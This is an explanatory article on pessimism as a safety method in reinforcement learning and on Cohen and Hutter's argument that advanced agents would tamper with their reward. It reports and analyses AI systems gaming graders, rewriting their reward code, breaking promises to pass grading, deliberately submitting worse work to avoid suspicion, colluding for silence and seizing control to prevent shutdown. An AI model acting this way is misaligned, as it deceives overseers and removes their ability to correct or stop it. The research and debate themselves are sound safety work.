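# Pessimism Under Uncertainty as a Safety Method in Reinforcement Learning

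## What does it mean for a learning agent to be pessimistic?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from experience to collect reward, a number that its designers arrange for it to receive when things go well. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by how it would turn out under the worst hypothesis about the world that the agent still finds plausible. This can lower a plan's rating a lot when its results are unknown, but only a little when they are well understood, so the agent mostly keeps to what it understands. Since 2020 Michael K. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and co-authors have developed the idea into a safety method for advanced agents, whose designers cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong.

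The formal setting is small. At each timestep $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The record of everything before time $t$ is the history, $h_{<t}$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps the history to the next action, possibly at random. A *world-model* $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the environment: for any history and action, it gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. A policy and a world-model together fix the probability of every possible future, and therefore an average over futures. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define the *value* of a policy in a world-model as

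$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the futures that can follow the history $h_{<t}$, each weighted by its probability under $\pi$ and $\nu$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The $1-\gamma$ in front only rescales the sum, so an agent that receives 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

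The agent does not know which world-model is true. It starts with a *prior*, a weight $w(\nu)$ for each world-model, and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that the world-model gave to what actually happened:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \propto w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

After rescaling to sum to 1, the new weights are the *posterior*. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages value over the posterior and picks the policy with the best average. A pessimistic agent takes some set $\mathcal{M}'$ of world-models that remain plausible and picks the policy

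$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}'} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

Almost everything then depends on how the agent draws the line around $\mathcal{M}'$.

### Ignorance and chance

The minimum in that formula is taken over hypotheses rather than outcomes, which distinguishes pessimism from risk aversion in the everyday sense.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.4 at each step, or toss a coin that pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails. The coin on offer is either coin A, which the agent knows is fair, or coin B, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The agent gives each hypothesis about coin B a weight of one half. For a single toss, either coin gives it a 50% chance of 1, so a risk-averse agent that looks only at the odds of each payoff has to treat them alike. A pessimistic agent values coin A at 0.5 and tosses it. If offered coin B, it takes the sure reward, because the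 10% hypothesis is still plausible and it therefore values the coin at 0.1.

If someone else now tosses coin B ten times and gets eight heads, Bayes' rule moves the odds between the two hypotheses from even to 531,441 to 1 ($9^6$) in favour of the 90% coin. The bad hypothesis drops out of any sensible plausible set, so the pessimist now values coin B at 0.9, whereas ten tosses of coin A would not have changed how it values either coin.

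Uncertainty is *aleatoric* when it comes from chance in the world itself and *epistemic* when it comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether it means head or tail as they are about a coin toss, but they can find the answer in a dictionary. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, though not always quickly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual rate for estimating a coin's bias as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of tosses, so halving the error takes four times the data.

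Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction matters because an agent can often decline, wait, or find out more before choosing. Finding out more is useful with coin B but not with coin A. Bayesians often object that the distinction is useless, because an agent that must choose now has one overall probability for each outcome, and where that probability came from doesn't change the best bet. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced choices.

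Pessimism gives no protection against gambles whose odds the agent knows. An agent certain that an action has a 10% chance of wrecking it will still take the action if the average outcome is good enough. Risk aversion, by contrast, gives no protection against errors in the agent's estimate of the odds. One standard form minimises the average loss over the worst few percent of cases, but to find those cases the agent needs the distribution of losses, and an estimate from little data can be badly wrong about them. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue that neither kind of caution is enough alone, and combine them in one decision rule with two settings. One controls how far the rule concentrates on bad outcomes, and the other controls how wide a set of distributions counts as plausible. When the first is neutral, the rule minimises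 expected loss under the worst plausible distribution, which is pessimism without risk aversion.

A pessimistic agent's value estimates are low by design, but they need not stay so. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) analyses a related agent that applies a risk measure to its uncertainty about the environment's parameters. Its estimates tend to fall below the true values, and the gap grows with risk aversion and shrinks as the agent gathers data.

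Left alone, a pessimistic agent never tosses coin B, because each toss is a losing bet under the 10% hypothesis, so it never gets the data that could show the hypothesis is wrong. If the coin is in fact the good one, the agent gives up more than half of the available reward forever. Pessimistic designs therefore tend to come with a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy that sometimes acts in the agent's place.

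### Optimism and traps

The usual approach to exploration is optimism, the reverse of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter took their formula from an optimistic agent that Peter Sunehag and Hutter had described in 2015, and replaced its maximum over world-models with a minimum. The optimistic agent values coin B at 0.9 and tosses it at once. If the coin is good, the agent has found the best available action. If the coin is bad, a run of tails soon reveals this, and the agent returns to the sure 0.4 after losing an average of 0.3 per toss. Learning this way does little harm in an environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

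Now suppose the rules change so that after the first tails, all rewards are 0 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, tossing at every step still has a value of about 0.47 under the hypothesis of a 90% coin. This is more than the sure 0.4, so the optimist still tosses. If the coin is the bad one, the first toss eliminates all future reward nine times out of ten, and the agent can't use what it has learned about coin B. A situation like this, from which no later action can recover the lost value, is a *trap*.

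Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) list the forms this assumption takes. In bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses an action and nothing carries over between rounds, it is enough to assume that rewards are bounded, because this limits the harm from any one mistake. Richer problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states in which the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state and action. There the theory typically assumes either that the environment resets after every episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other, a condition called *ergodicity*. A helicopter that is learning to fly violates ergodicity because it cannot recover by itself from a crash, as García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on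 Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Learning is much harder without the assumption. In the "Heaven or Hell problem", which Liaw and Plaut take from earlier work by Plaut and colleagues, one of two actions brings unbounded reward and the other unbounded loss. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so no learning rule does better than guessing. Liaw and Plaut also proved two results for an agent that can either act or abstain, where the losses from acting can grow without limit as inputs become less familiar. If the inputs are spread widely enough, an agent that always acts on the first round can face an infinite expected loss relative to the best policy. And if every input is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall per round shrinks to zero, because there is no safe place to start learning.

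The most general result of this kind is a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). It applies to agents with *strong asymptotic optimality*, which means that in every environment a computer could simulate, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero with probability 1. The best achievable value is always measured from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap where every policy is equally bad still counts as optimal.

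Even this lenient guarantee is dangerous, because an agent that meets it must keep trying every computable plan in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, the "No Heaven" assumption, which rules out near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent tries a plan in such a situation six times and then never again. A second environment could match the real one exactly until the seventh try and give maximal reward forever after it. The agent's history fits both environments equally well, so it would also stop after six tries in the second. Its value there would not approach the best achievable, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies to any finite number of tries.

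To prove the theorem, suppose that destruction stays accessible, meaning that some recurring situation offers a plan with at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent. After $n$ separate tries, the chance of survival is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, five hundred tries leave less than a 1% chance. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world with no way left to destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. The proof doesn't depend on what destruction means, so any event must either happen or become permanently inaccessible. A weaker guarantee, optimality only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

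The theorem sets no time limit, so the fatal experiment might be extremely far off. It applies only to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, so a designer can avoid it, at least in theory, by ruling some out. "Incapacitated" also covers some good outcomes, since an agent may still be useful after engineers have blocked every lethal option. But the result does mean that an agent with this guarantee never learns enough to stop being reckless. Cohen and colleagues also argue, rightly it seems, that assuming ergodicity is riskier than assuming a particular kind of noise. An algorithm built for one kind of noise usually does only slightly worse on another, whereas one built for a world without traps can fail completely in a world that has them.

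An agent that avoids a dangerous action may never learn whether that action was best, so it can fail to be asymptotically optimal. Bayesian agents can rationally stop exploring in this way. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a second action pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with even odds that the date never comes. Trying the second action immediately has an average value of 0.5875, so the agent prefers it to the safe action. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the second action will never pay has risen to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up. However, whether a Bayesian agent stops exploring before it reaches a trap depends on its prior, and averaging over possible outcomes does not guarantee that it will. Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent called Mentee,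 which leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Worst-case methods before 2020

Planning for the worst was not new. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the field's reliance on averages and proposed the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible result. The survey by García and Fernández reproduces his example. One policy has an average return of $311 + 2\gamma$ but may bring only $44 + 2\gamma$; another brings $310 + 2\gamma$ every time. The average favours the first by a single point, and the worst case favours the second by 266. Heger's algorithm, $\hat{Q}$-learning, keeps an estimate for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, it updates the estimate to

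$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

The estimate for an action can only go down, so one freak accident lowers it permanently, even if the action goes well thousands of times afterwards.

Chris Gaskett tested the method in 2003 in a "cliff world" where moves have partly random results. García and Fernández report that he found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. His variant mixes the best and worst next actions, replacing the maximum in Heger's formula with $(1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q + \beta \min_{a'} Q$. (This $\beta$ is not the pessimism parameter of the 2020 agent.) At $\beta = 0.5$ the variant was about as pessimistic as Heger's $\hat{Q}$-learning but, unlike it, sometimes reached the goal. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, likewise judged the worst-case criterion too restrictive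 for most uses.

Gaskett's result applies to Heger's minimum, which is taken over chance outcomes, and not to pessimism in general. If every step near a cliff carries some probability of a slip, the worst case of every route along it is a fall, even after a million safe crossings. A minimum over hypotheses, by contrast, becomes less pessimistic as evidence rules hypotheses out. The result is still a reason to be careful about the size of the set of plausible hypotheses, since a set that never shrinks would keep an agent from acting just as thoroughly.

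Work on robust MDPs moved the minimum to the right place. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which reached journal publication in 2005, starts from a practical complaint: planners estimate the odds of moving between states from past data, then plan as if the estimates were exact, and small errors can ruin the plan. His remedy attaches to each state and action a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of candidate probabilities, built from statistical confidence regions, and plans against the worst member:

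$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_p\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The equation holds under a condition called rectangularity, which means the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in the next. This condition lets a computer solve the problem one state at a time, though Iyengar calls it inappropriate for some problems. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that suitable uncertainty sets require almost no extra computation. In their path-planning example, the robust route had a much shorter worst-case expected travel time even when they had only a crude guess of the level of uncertainty.

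Milder forms of pessimism are harder to compute. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that, within a broad class of risk measures, this state-by-state method works for only three objectives: the worst case, the best case and the average. Planning for a chosen percentile of the plausible models, a natural compromise, is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general algorithm for it.

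None of these methods deals with a failure that nobody has yet seen. $\hat{Q}$-learning lowers an action's value only after something bad has followed it. Robust MDPs do reason about errors in the model, but Cohen and Hutter point out that they assume approximate knowledge of the odds everywhere. An agent could get that knowledge only by exploring everywhere, including every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. A confidence region also shifts probability only among a fixed list of states, so a kind of disaster missing from the list has probability zero under every candidate model. And in a complex environment an agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so counts of past outcomes give little help.

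Cohen and Hutter take the worst case over world-models that predict from the entire history, weighted by the posterior. A failure can then count against a plan before it has ever occurred, if some plausible world-model predicts it. Reward tampering, in which an agent gains reward by interfering with the process that delivers it, is one such failure, because the agent's data contain no example of it until the first attempt succeeds.

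## Why would a capable agent tamper with its own reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that sound reasoning could lead a capable enough agent to tamper with its reward, even if its designers had a perfect way to measure what they want. Reward is a message about something in the world, and an agent that has to work out its goal from such messages may conclude that the goal is to receive them.

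### The box and the camera

The argument uses an example that is very favorable to the designers. They have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, and the number correctly measures how good the world is. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody has a complete model of the real world to give the agent, so it must learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

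The agent soon has a record of past rewards and at least two world-models that explain it. In the *distal model*, $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal model*, $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, reward equals the number the camera records. The names refer to how far each number is from the agent's own computation. Other proximal models are possible, such as one where reward is whatever signal travels down the wire behind the camera, but one is enough for the argument.

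As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models give the same probability to everything the agent has observed. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative weight where it started:

$$\frac{w(\mu_{\text{prox}}\mid h_{<t})}{w(\mu_{\text{dist}}\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{w(\mu_{\text{prox}})}{w(\mu_{\text{dist}})}$$

Ten more years of good behaviour and accurate reward would not change this ratio. The agent can find out which model is right with an experiment that Cohen and Hutter describe in an article for The Conversation. Say the box displays 0.6. The agent writes a 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. Because its reward arrives through the camera, the agent receives 1 and can rule out the distal model.

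The test could only have favored the proximal model, the hypothesis that the channel is what matters. Every reward the agent receives has passed through the channel, so no observation can count against that hypothesis. The proximal model is the better predictor of reward, and predicting reward is all the agent could do, so it did not misunderstand its task by favoring that model.

Whether the test is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Take an agent that earns 0.6 per step by honest work, and suppose the test costs it one whole step of reward. If the proximal model is wrong, the agent goes back to earning 0.6. If it is right, the agent can keep a 1 in front of the camera from then on (ignoring, for the moment, anyone who might object). With a weight of $w$ on the proximal model, testing has a value of $\gamma(0.6+0.4w)$, against 0.6 for carrying on as before. So the test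 pays whenever

$$w > \frac{1.5\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

The threshold is about 17% when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.15% when $\gamma = 0.999$, so a far-sighted agent should run the test even if it thinks the proximal model is very probably wrong.

In the interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host of the podcast Hear This Idea suggested that designers could show the agent some pieces of paper during training and tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would have to convey "doesn't count" somehow, perhaps with a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which fits the new data. This model is slightly more complicated than the earlier one, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses would give it slightly less weight. Cohen said he would like someone to find out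 whether enough measures like this could make an agent ignore the proximal model altogether.

### The six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition, restates and defends each of them. In slightly plainer words than his, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human does. People can think of the proximal model, so the agent will think of it too.
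2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on that understanding. This gets the agent from having two hypotheses to wanting to test them.
3. An advanced agent probably has no large inductive bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. An inductive bias is a preference among hypotheses that the agent has before it sees any data. With a large enough bias here, the agent would never bother with the test.
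4. Experiments that tell the two models apart are possible, and both models agree that they cost little. Otherwise the agent might be curious and still leave the question alone.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, then an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. This supplies the means to take lasting control of the reward.
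6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. The game here is against people who would like to stop it.

Cohen does not think these assumptions hold for every agent. The assumption about bias plausibly fails for a chess program that has only ever observed chessboards. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one with a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to represent computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen also argues that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, and so would not be very capable. That inference seems hasty, because people hold a few convictions that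 no evidence could shift and are still competent elsewhere, and a designer would need to give the agent only one such conviction.

The pessimistic agent, which Cohen designed, is a known exception to the assumption about rational learning. It understands what it might learn from the test but declines to run it, because the test goes badly under some plausible world-model. Cohen claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will tend to produce agents that satisfy the assumption unless there is a deliberate effort to avoid it.

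Cohen also acknowledges in the essay that his original argument needed the test to be possible, an assumption he had not listed separately. An agent that knows it will never see another reward cannot learn which model is right, however clever it is. He excuses the omission on the grounds that an impossible experiment has infinite cost, which is why the list includes possibility alongside low cost.

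Cohen estimated how likely the assumptions are to fail, deliberately erring towards optimism. He considered a future in which at least ten groups run extremely advanced, long-term agents without trying to avoid the six assumptions. He gave a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of those agents, a 30% chance that the one about cheap experiments fails for at least 30%, and a 25% chance that the one about bias fails for at least 35%. These failures don't reduce the danger much, because it takes only one agent that satisfies all six assumptions. He put the chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption at 10%. Together with his estimates for laws, enforcement and other ways out, this gave at most a 61% chance of survival. The figures are his guesses and don't follow from the formal argument, but they show which parts of it he thinks are weakest.

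### From tampering to catastrophe

An agent that prefers the camera's number to the box's number might sit harmlessly in a corner, holding up its piece of paper. The assumptions about hypotheses, learning, bias and experiments support only the claim that the agent would have this preference, not that it would endanger humans. The University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, bases the conclusion about human survival on two further assumptions: that the agent can gain enormous power and that it would win a direct contest with humans. Cohen and Hutter make the same separation in The Conversation.

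If an agent sat in a corner with a piece of paper, someone would soon take the paper away. An agent that cares about reward far into the future would do better to make interference impossible first. Even then, there would always be some risk of an asteroid or a cosmic ray damaging the camera, and more energy could always reduce that risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with humans for all the energy it could get, including the energy they need to grow food.

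The hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen whether a less ambitious plan would be enough for the agent. He replied that it could seal its room, but a comet might still hit, and an agent that can raise its chance of permanent maximal reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ will do so. It could perhaps overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world, but people would notice and shut it down the next day, so it would have to take over the world as well.

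Cohen also did not expect other AI systems to be reliable guards. If they satisfy the same assumptions, they would also want to control their own rewards, and the most advanced agent could offer to arrange this for all of them in return for their silence. They would have little reason to refuse. Two evenly matched agents with directly opposed goals might restrain each other for a time, but he considered this unstable because any mistake by one would give the other an advantage.

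One commenter on Cohen's essay accepted that advanced agents may intervene in their reward but could not see how catastrophe follows from the six assumptions alone. The objection is reasonable in the case of the comet, where moving from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ raises the agent's value by at most 0.0000009. An exact maximiser with nothing better to do would go to great lengths for that gain. An agent whose value estimates are off by a thousandth would not notice it, and none of the six assumptions guarantees more precise estimates. But the risk that people will switch the agent off is much larger than one in a million, and even a crude planner could see the benefit of removing it. Near-perfect optimisation is therefore necessary for the claim that the agent would use up all available energy, but not for the claim that it would try to take control away from people.

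When a host asked whether a somewhat advanced agent might do somewhat less damage, Cohen doubted that the argument would hold. An agent that cannot take over the world will be shut off if it does anything that looks bad, so misbehaving would be a poor way to collect reward. His theory therefore predicts that a rational agent will behave well until it is strong enough to take over, which makes the theory awkward to test on weaker agents.

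### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a more hopeful treatment of the same problem. (Hutter is a co-author of both papers.) It examines when tampering is an *instrumental goal*, meaning that it helps the agent get what it is after, and distinguishes two kinds. *Reward function tampering* changes the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. *Input tampering* corrupts the information. Putting the piece of paper in front of the camera is input tampering, and rewriting the program that reads the camera's image would be reward function tampering.

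They use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the agent's decisions, facts about the environment and the quantity the agent maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows show causal effects.

An agent may have an incentive to influence anything that lies on a path from its decision to the quantity it maximises. If the reward function lies on such a path, the agent may gain by changing it. The remedy is to redesign the agent to remove that path. For example, an agent can rank plans by its current reward function, even for a future in which the function would be different. A plan to install a more generous function then gains nothing, because the current function scores the plan. Everitt and colleagues describe separate design principles for preventing tampering with inputs, and show that a combined design can prevent tampering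 with either the inputs or the reward function from being an instrumental goal.

Cohen rejects most of this. He argues that an agent that optimises its current reward function still has an incentive to feed that function observations that score highly, and might build other agents to ensure this. As he reads it, the remedy for input tampering requires an agent that already knows its environment, but nobody can write down a correct model of the real world. He also argues that function tampering isn't a real problem for agents that plan with a world-model. If the designers supply the reward function, the agent doesn't need to model it, and without a model of how its actions could change the function, it won't plan to change it.

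The criticism of the input remedy is serious, because the trouble with the two models began with the unknown environment. Cohen exempts model-free agents from the claim about phantoms. These agents learn what to do without planning through an explicit world-model, and the usual reinforcement learning methods for training language models are model-free. When a language model trained this way writes code, the script that scores the code may be a file on the same computer. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experimental setup based on this, in which a language model in training has permission to edit its own evaluator and so can get high scores whether or not its solutions are correct. The paper concedes that the setup is artificial, since in practice it is usually simpler to deny the model access to the tests, but the agent in it can plainly alter its reward function.

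### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

The agent discussed so far maximises reward by definition. Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" disputes that training produces such agents, and the hosts of Hear This Idea raised this objection with Cohen.

Turner was mainly concerned with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. Reward changes the network, but the network need not have reward as a goal, or even represent it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which presumably had to do with trash. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no obvious reason to seize it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button itself could change its goals so that they no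 longer concern trash. Selecting agents for high reward also doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few humans spend their lives trying to maximise it.

Cohen's main reply concerns agents that must learn new tasks as they go. Such an agent might play a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to find out what raises the score, and the remaining rounds to raise it. The agent therefore treats some observation as evidence about its goal, and Cohen calls any such observation reward. Once the agent finds that learning what produces reward and then pursuing it works in new games, it should at least consider doing the same elsewhere. Cohen thinks it would take very strong evidence to show that an agent could collect reward far better than any human without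 trying to.

Cohen also translates Turner's view into his own framework. When Turner describes an agent that just wants to win at chess, Cohen describes one that is convinced reward comes from winning at chess, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. In Cohen's terms, Turner predicts that trained agents will have a huge inductive bias in favour of the distal model, so the disagreement is about the third assumption. The translation is useful because it turns a dispute about what agents "want" into a question about how they generalise.

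Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and rather stupid optimiser, and that sperm banks have not existed long enough for it to adapt human behaviour to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a good world-model could train a policy on imagined situations of this kind before they arose. He attributes most people's lack of interest in chasing dopamine to innate instincts, since many human goals don't come from reinforcement learning.

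One commenter on the essay objected that Cohen had misread his opponents, who do allow for innate reward circuits in the brain. The same commenter gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about. The monk thus generates the right hypothesis but does not act on it. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives do not matter if it is in fact working to maximise reward. He also conceded that he had worded the first assumption badly, since he meant it to imply that the agent deliberately models where its reward comes from. Another commenter argued that someone who plays a video game to win does not want a high score from cheating, and so behaves differently from a reward-maximiser.

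That last objection is central. Cohen's game example shows that a capable agent must use reward as evidence about what to do. It does not show what the agent will do when it can get the reward without the thing the reward was evidence of, as it can by tampering. His argument is strongest for an agent that plans explicitly and keeps revising its goal as it receives new rewards. It is weaker for a network that stops learning before deployment, which may simply continue with the habits it learned in training.

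Turner has since moved somewhat closer to Cohen's view. In 2022 he doubted that an agent early in training would have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. By 2025 he accepted that language models learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce a system that reliably chooses more reward over finishing its task.

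### Tampering in trained models

People often call any cheating by a language model "reward hacking", which makes the evidence for reward tampering look more conclusive than it is. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates cheating on a task from exploiting a flawed reward during training. A model that cheats at chess is cheating on a task, perhaps because it learned to from a flawed reward, or perhaps just because it is very eager to satisfy the user. Neither kind of cheating amounts to an attempt to control the reward itself.

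An early experiment looked at that last step. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to what appeared to be the code that computed its own reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner counts the low rate as support for his view, but it does little to decide between his view and Cohen's, because a rational agent of the kind Cohen describes would also leave the code alone if it expected people to find out. The experiment does show that a model can go from milder gaming to tampering without any training on tampering.

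The most informative study so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI. It addresses the same difficulty as the box and the camera. An automated process, the *grader*, scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that does what the developers intend behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

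They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a world where the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. Simply stating the preferences in a prompt would not work as well, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the developer $D$ does not, then the measure is

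$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the second authority. The second authority is essential because, in preliminary tests with only the grader, models inferred that users probably liked the features the grader liked. A shift in behaviour could then have been a response to either the grader's preferences or the users' presumed preferences.

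The researchers applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With the beliefs reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

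Højmark and colleagues tested whether later copies were simply better at absorbing documents. They used harmless features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and several authorities. They trained 36 versions of each of four copies and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew over the run, whether it was set against the user, the developer or an invented European law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which is hard to explain if the model had only become better at absorbing documents. But the increase was much less clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

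They also tried the method on models whose training history was known. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on one feature of style. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. So learning to cheat seems to make a model favour its grader more in general, but the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

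These results count against a strong version of Turner's view. If training reliably gave models a large bias towards what their developers intend, a change of belief about the grader would not have changed the late copy of o3's behaviour so much. The results also make the third assumption more believable, at least for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning and no safety training. But a model that lies because it thinks the grader will approve is still working within the grader's rules. "Reward is whatever the grader approves of" is closer to the proximal end than "reward is what the developers want", but still far from "reward is a number in a certain memory cell". The experiment did not give the model a chance to seize the grader, so it could not show whether the model would do so.

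Other observations bear on the first assumption, about hypotheses. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 copies reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some copies opened the grading script or searched for it, in up to a third of samples. Reading the script is an easier way to find the proximal model than Cohen's piece-of-paper experiment, because the script shows how the score is computed and the model's training text covers how reinforcement learning works. But reading a script is weaker evidence than running the experiment would be of the rational, long-term planning that the second assumption requires.

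Models also think about grading without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report that accompanied the model. A monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

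There is much less evidence on the assumptions that lead to catastrophe. According to another system card that Højmark and colleagues cite, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a small example of the concealment that Cohen expects from an agent that wants to keep its reward. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. An agent that met all six assumptions would presumably have been caught less often.

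## Which assumptions of the tampering argument can be dropped, and at what price?

The argument for tampering needs all six of its assumptions, so its conclusion no longer follows if a designer can reliably make one of them false. Cohen and colleagues, who make the argument, discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as possible approaches, and have concerns about all five. Other researchers have proposed more. Every proposal requires giving up something a developer would like to keep, usually some of the agent's ability.

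### A world the agent already knows

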